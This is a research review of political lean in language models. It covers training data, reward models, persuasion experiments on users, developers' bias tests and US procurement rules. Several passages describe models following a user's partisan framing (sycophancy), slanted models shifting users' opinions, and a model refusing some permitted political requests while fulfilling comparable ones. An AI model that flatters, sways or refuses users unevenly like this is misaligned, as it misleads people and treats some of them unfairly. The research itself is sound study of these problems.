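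Rozado gave the same tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families and calls the result inconclusive. The models scored close to the centre, which, like the nearly even scores of OpinionQA's base model, would seem to suggest that the lean doesn't come from the training text. But 42% of their responses were invalid, and their scores were barely distinguishable from those of random answers. Even the valid responses were hard to interpret, and in a sample Rozado agreed with the software that classified them only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for the assistants. A base model could have absorbed a lean from its training text that becomes measurable only once SFT has taught it to answer questions coherently.

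Rozado also used SFT to make left-wing, right-wing and moderate versions of GPT-3.5. Each partisan version needed only about 7 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from magazines, books and machine-written answers. All three versions moved towards their intended positions. SFT can give a model a lean with little data, but this doesn't establish that it gave the 24 assistants theirs. Rozado warns against treating the results as evidence that developers deliberately give their models a lean.

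### What reward models favour, and who the raters are

RLHF can push a model left only if its reward model favours left-leaning answers. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found this preference in all three open reward models they tested. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic, and compared the scores each reward model gave them. The largest reward model had the biggest gap, but the three also differed in their training data, so size may not explain the difference.

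Fulay and colleagues then trained 12 reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of the Pythia base model and four datasets, which covered everyday facts, science, facts from Wikipedia and questions that tempt models into false answers. Eleven of the 12 scored left-leaning statements higher, even though nobody asked raters for political preferences.

The researchers ruled out political examples in the data as the cause by removing the few they found, about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. They also tested whether style was responsible. If false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more words like "not", for instance, a reward model could confuse the two. A simple model that learned only short word sequences showed a similar lean on the everyday facts but not on the other three datasets, so style is at most part of the explanation.

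Another possible explanation is that the left-leaning statements were more often true. This is plausible for climate science, but the truth-trained models leaned left more strongly on labour unions than on climate change, and they favoured right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements more convincingly. The Pythia models may instead have learned to associate accurate writing with left-leaning sources from their original training text, which would make that text the underlying cause. Fulay and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

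The most familiar explanation is that the raters lean left. This could account for the lean in the three open reward models, but not in the truth-trained ones. There is also little evidence about raters' politics. OpenAI published the nationalities and ages of its 2022 raters, but these don't reveal their political views. Rozado suggests that the instructions raters receive, or the cultural norms around them, could produce an unintended lean.

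Many newer preference datasets don't rely on human raters for each comparison. Bhatia and colleagues note that widely used ones often contain machine-written answers scored by an existing reward model. This could spread one model's lean to others, and Rozado suggests this may have happened when other developers trained on ChatGPT's answers.

Liu and colleagues showed that such a transfer is possible. They collected answers to ordinary tasks, including maths problems, from models with a known political lean, then trained smaller models on those answers. In every comparison, the smaller models' opinions shifted towards those of the model that supplied the answers. But Rozado doubts that this explains the lean of all 24 assistants, because ChatGPT's answers would have to make up a large part of every model's post-training data.

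### The political content of the training text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether political text changes a model during pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. They continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit, then gave them the Political Compass test.

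Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. In the largest shift, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller, and the models did not move to the extremes even when trained on more text or on the same text more times. Partisan text can therefore change a model's lean, but overriding what the model learned first is hard.

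The shifts also affected practical tasks. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. Those previously trained on left-leaning text were generally better at spotting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ people, while those previously trained on right-leaning text tended to be better at spotting it against men and white people. The differences were only a few percentage points. On misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning media and more lenient with outlets such as CNN, and the right-leaning versions showed the opposite pattern.

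Whether ordinary training data leans left is a separate question. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the data behind three open model families and had language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their 2026 revision reports these ratios:

| Training data | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
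|---|---|
| Pretraining (four datasets) | 1.7–2.6 |
| SFT (OLMo 3) | 6.3 |
| DPO (OLMo 3) | 4.5 |

Only about 5% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents leaned left or right. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher.

Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions expressed in the training data with those of the models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. To measure the models' positions, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires in many wordings. The average correlation across seven pairs of models and datasets was 0.88. The OLMo 3 base model already leaned in the same direction as its later versions, and the SFT data took significantly stronger positions than the pretraining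 data on five of the eight issues. These findings are consistent with pretraining setting the direction of the lean and post-training strengthening it.

But a correlation over eight issues doesn't prove that the data caused the models' positions. With so few issues, the estimates are imprecise: for the Falcon model, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98, and for Pythia it is not statistically significant. The four pretraining datasets are also similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model could match another model's data almost as well as its own. A language model classified the documents' positions, and any lean of its own could make the data look more like the models. A stronger test would be to change the political content of the pretraining data, retrain the model and check whether its positions change.

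*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) covered more issues and found weaker correlations. On 32 US Supreme Court cases, the positions of two earlier OLMo models correlated with their pretraining data at 0.57 and 0.63. They did not correlate significantly with post-training data, in contrast to Ceron and colleagues' results for OLMo 3. Six of the eight models tested also correlated significantly with OLMo's pretraining data, including GPT-4o, whose training data is secret. A match between a model and a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model got its opinions from that dataset.

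### When post-training makes answers more balanced

Post-training can also make a model's answers less partisan. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and assistant versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The base model completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", but wrote that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people". The assistant called abortion a complex topic and listed arguments on both sides. Rozado attributes the apparent neutrality of the five base models to a similar mix of left-wing and right-wing answers.

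Tam also measured partisanship inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier that uses a network's internal activity to tell Republican text from Democratic text. Tam had trained the probe in earlier work on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Across the 84 prompts, the base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, while the assistant's ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, less than a quarter as wide.

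However, Tam fitted the probe to the assistant's internal activity, not the base model's. The base model's scores may therefore not measure partisanship in the same way, and part of the narrowing could reflect other differences between the two networks. Tam acknowledges this limit. The contrast in the written answers doesn't depend on the probe, but it can't be traced to a particular part of post-training. Meta used SFT, DPO and a step that keeps the best of several sampled answers, but no reinforcement learning.

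In another test, Tam strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with attacks on Joe Biden. The base model then called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the assistant still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan patterns in place but largely stopped them from affecting the text. In Tam's earlier work, however, strengthening the probe's overall partisan direction made the same assistant write partisan text, though not always for the intended side.

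## How do such answers affect users, and what have developers and governments done?

Talking to a politically slanted model can shift the opinions people report immediately afterwards. It is much less clear whether the shift lasts, and some of the main experiments used models that researchers had deliberately slanted. OpenAI and Anthropic now test their models for political bias and train them to be more balanced. The US government requires the language models it buys to be neutral.

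### Experiments on users

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to argue that social media is either good or bad. Participants then filled in a survey about social media, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant's slant affected both what participants wrote and the views they reported in the survey.

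The effect on the posts arises partly because a writer who accepts a suggested sentence also accepts the opinion in it. The effect on the survey answers is more worrying, but participants took the survey after the writing task, so it can't show whether they still held the new opinion a week later. Social media is also a less partisan topic than abortion or a presidential election, and views on it may be easier to change.

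*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found that 18 models favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and more strongly after instruction tuning and RLHF. In its experiment, 935 American voters talked about the candidates with a model that had not been told to persuade anyone. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that these brief conversations reduced stated support for Trump among roughly 20% of his supporters. Biden's lead among all participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. These changes were measured right after the conversations, not on election day, so they don't necessarily mean that votes changed.

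In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had participants complete political tasks while chatting with a liberal, a conservative or a neutral model. People who used a slanted model were more likely to adopt opinions and make decisions that matched its slant, even when they supported the other party. Participants who knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

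Of the three studies, only Potter's tested models' default political lean. The other two are better evidence of what a company or government could achieve by deliberately slanting a model.

The total effect also depends on how often people discuss politics with chatbots. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. About 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for, which is roughly 2% of the election conversations.

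The shares of American conversations about politics and elections rose as the vote approached. On Election Day, about 10% touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters usually know little about such contests, so a slanted answer could matter more there than in a presidential race.

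### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, which cover 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. For example, one prompt about the Mexican border refers to "racist border militarization", and another describes the country as "being invaded". Good answers should be equally objective for all five versions.

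GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded every answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view as illegitimate
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when several are legitimate
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models, including o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107). Answers to neutral or mildly slanted prompts showed little or no bias. Charged prompts produced moderate bias, and liberal ones had a larger effect than conservative ones. That difference is compatible with a left lean, but the mechanism resembles sycophancy because the model is following the user's framing.

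OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including those to requests for recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. If politics were as common on ChatGPT as on Claude.ai, the rate among political answers could be nearly 0.2%, which is still low. But OpenAI wrote the definition of bias, the reference answers used to check the grader and the grader's rules, so the figure measures how well ChatGPT meets OpenAI's own standard.

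### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to opposing requests, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for one defending the Republicans'. A pair counts as even-handed if both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. The test separately records how often the model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

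| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

In the test, Claude had a system prompt, a set of instructions given before the conversation starts, with directions to be even-handed on politics. GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that this difference can affect the scores, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may be partly due to the instructions.

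Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed. It uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of written traits, a method it calls character training. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

Later Claude models score higher. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's testing, gives a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gains came from requests for humorous political stories and for arguments to convince the user. In October 2026, Anthropic reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). With scores this high, the test can no longer show much difference between new Claude models.

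### Can AI models grade political bias?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers in Anthropic's 2025 comparison, including its own. A grader that shares the political lean of the model it grades may fail to detect it. For example, it could rate a left-leaning essay as better supported because it rates the conclusion as more plausible.

Anthropic therefore had other models grade some of the answers. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's appendix on the GPT-5 check, which used 250 prompts, the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair when one answer only noted that the issue was complex, while Sonnet 4.5 marked the pair down because that answer had not done what the user asked. Llama 4's score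 of 66% depends partly on how strict the grader is.

The check makes it unlikely that Claude favoured its own answers. Both graders could still share a political lean, since models from both companies lean left on questionnaires. Politically balanced panels of people could test for this, though their members would agree with each other less often than the models do.

The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, ran a smaller test with judges from Alibaba and Google. They rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. These results are consistent with a very high score, but 36 pairs are too few to distinguish 99% from 90%.

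### Even-handed essays and one-sided choices

A model can pass Anthropic's test and still lean left on a questionnaire. Suppose it assigns a 55% probability to "yes" and 45% to "no" when asked whether to raise the minimum wage. It can still be even-handed when a user requests an essay for each side, by writing two equally good ones. But if it has to choose an answer on a questionnaire and always gives the more probable one, it will choose "yes" every time.

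Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on Anthropic's test of even-handedness but leaned left on Törnberg and Schimmel's questionnaires. Which result matters more depends on the use. A student who wants both sides of a debate benefits from even-handedness, but a company that has a model rank policy proposals without human review should worry about the model's political leaning.

### Training for consistency

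Phan and colleagues study what they call covert political bias, in which a model states no position but treats comparable subjects differently. Neither a questionnaire nor a quick reading would reveal this bias. For example, they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. It wrote a long critique of Christianity and its institutions, but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and criticised particular laws, governments and movements instead.

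Their test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and asks for both positive and negative texts about each. An AI judge scores the texts on two measures. Sentiment consistency is whether the two texts use similar framing, caveats and standards of proof, so a model that hedges everything can score well on it. Helpfulness consistency is whether the texts do what the user asked, which means a model can score well by enthusiastically arguing whatever it is told.

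To improve both, Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on roughly 1,000 prompts. For half of them, the reward depended only on helpfulness. For the other half, they used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, and rewarded the model for landing midway between the two. The reward for these prompts was

$$r = r_{\text{bias}} \times r_{\text{help}}$$

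where $r_{\text{bias}}$ is highest for a balanced answer and $r_{\text{help}}$ is highest for a useful one. Multiplying them prevents the model from earning much by being evasive. If a perfectly balanced but evasive answer gets 1 for balance and 0.1 for helpfulness, its reward is only 0.1. Adding the two numbers would give it 1.1 out of a possible 2.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness prompts |
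|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The trained model beat every other model on the first two measures, but training had rewarded it for very similar qualities. Its improvement on Anthropic's prompts is stronger evidence, because those prompts were worded quite differently from the training prompts. When Phan and colleagues had the model choose between policy proposals, its preferences were more centrist than before training but stayed in the same range.

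The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading because the measure doesn't compare how helpful a model is to each side. The judge scores each answer separately and the researchers average the scores, so a model that is fully helpful to one side and half as helpful to the other gets 75%, the same as a model that is 75% helpful to both. The measure detects refusals and hedging, but it doesn't by itself show whether they affect one side more.

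Some of the pairs are also disputable. Obama and Reagan held the same office, but gun control is a policy and Second Amendment rights are a constitutional guarantee, so a fair writer might describe them differently. If Gemini's left-leaning sample answers are milder than its right-leaning ones, the midpoint between them will be off-centre, and the trained model will learn to treat that midpoint as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this second problem.

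When the researchers put Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions in the system prompts of Claude models, sentiment consistency rose but helpfulness consistency fell by about as much.

### What should a fair model say?

These tests assume that a fair model treats both sides alike. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways a model could respect people's differing values when answering a question such as "Should abortion be legal?"

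An Overton-pluralistic model gives the range of reasonable answers to a question. It might explain the arguments for a right to abortion, a ban, and a limit at some stage of pregnancy. The developer has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Users who wanted a direct answer get a longer one without a conclusion.

A steerably pluralistic model adopts a perspective the user requests. It could answer as a Catholic who opposes abortion or as a feminist who supports access to it. This gives users control, but it can reinforce what they already believe. The model may also produce a stereotype, as Anthropic's early model did when asked to answer as a Russian.

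A distributionally pluralistic model matches the spread of opinion in a chosen population. If 60% of that population wanted abortion to be legal, the model would say it should be legal in 60% of conversations and that it shouldn't in the rest. This is useful for simulating a survey, but in a chat, two people asking the same question may get opposite answers. The model also reproduces the population's prejudices, and someone has to choose the population. RLHF makes distributional pluralism particularly hard to achieve, because it tends to make models overstate the majority's share.

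OpenAI's stated goal is for ChatGPT to be objective by default, with the user in control, which combines the first two forms. Anthropic similarly says Claude should offer balanced information without volunteering opinions, and make the best case for most viewpoints if asked.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that developers can only approximate neutrality, because people disagree about what it is and because training data, algorithms and users all introduce bias. Choosing either "foetus" or "unborn child" favours one side of the abortion debate. Giving both sides equal space favours the weaker one if the evidence is lopsided. But neutrality can be a matter of degree. A model that writes a full essay for one party and refuses to write one for the other is clearly less neutral than a model that helps both, and a developer can fix that without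 settling what neutrality is.

### The US government's rules

Anthropic published its 2025 test while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against what it calls "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). In July 2025, Trump had signed an executive order that set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The ideological neutrality principle requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

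The order also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. So an agency's model could still draft a one-sided speech on request.

The White House Office of Management and Budget followed with guidance in December 2025. It told agencies to obtain documents from vendors, including the model's acceptable-use policy and information about how the model works, and to give users a way to report outputs that break the two principles.

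On 20 October 2026, the Pentagon issued a memo telling its buyers how to apply these rules. Harper reports that compliance is mandatory and that the memo supplies templates for choosing the transparency requirements, asking vendors for evidence and writing the principles into contracts. Buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. They must get enough information to judge whether a model complies, although a reseller may know much less about it than its developer does.

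There is a reasonable case for such rules. Asking vendors how they trained and tested a model is a modest demand, and governments expect civil servants to work without favouring a party. A model that summarises public comments or drafts policy options could introduce a slant that nobody notices, and the experiments on users suggest that this slant could influence the officials who read its work.

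The main objection to Trump's order is that it lets the government define neutrality to suit itself. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* observes that the order's definition of bias leans towards the government's own position on contested issues, including DEI. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to avoid answers the administration dislikes, and if it sells the same model to the public, the public gets the adjusted answers too. Axios also reports that technology companies were changing their policies to placate Republican critics before Trump signed the order.

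The two principles can also conflict. When the evidence favours one party's position, a truthful answer may look partisan, and an official then has to decide which principle the model has broken.

The ban on intentional bias may miss most of the problem, because a model can develop a political lean without anyone intending it. A developer could truthfully state that it encoded no partisan judgments and still deliver a model that leans left. To detect the lean, an agency would have to test the model's answers as well as read the vendor's documents, and it would first have to choose among tests that rank the same models differently.
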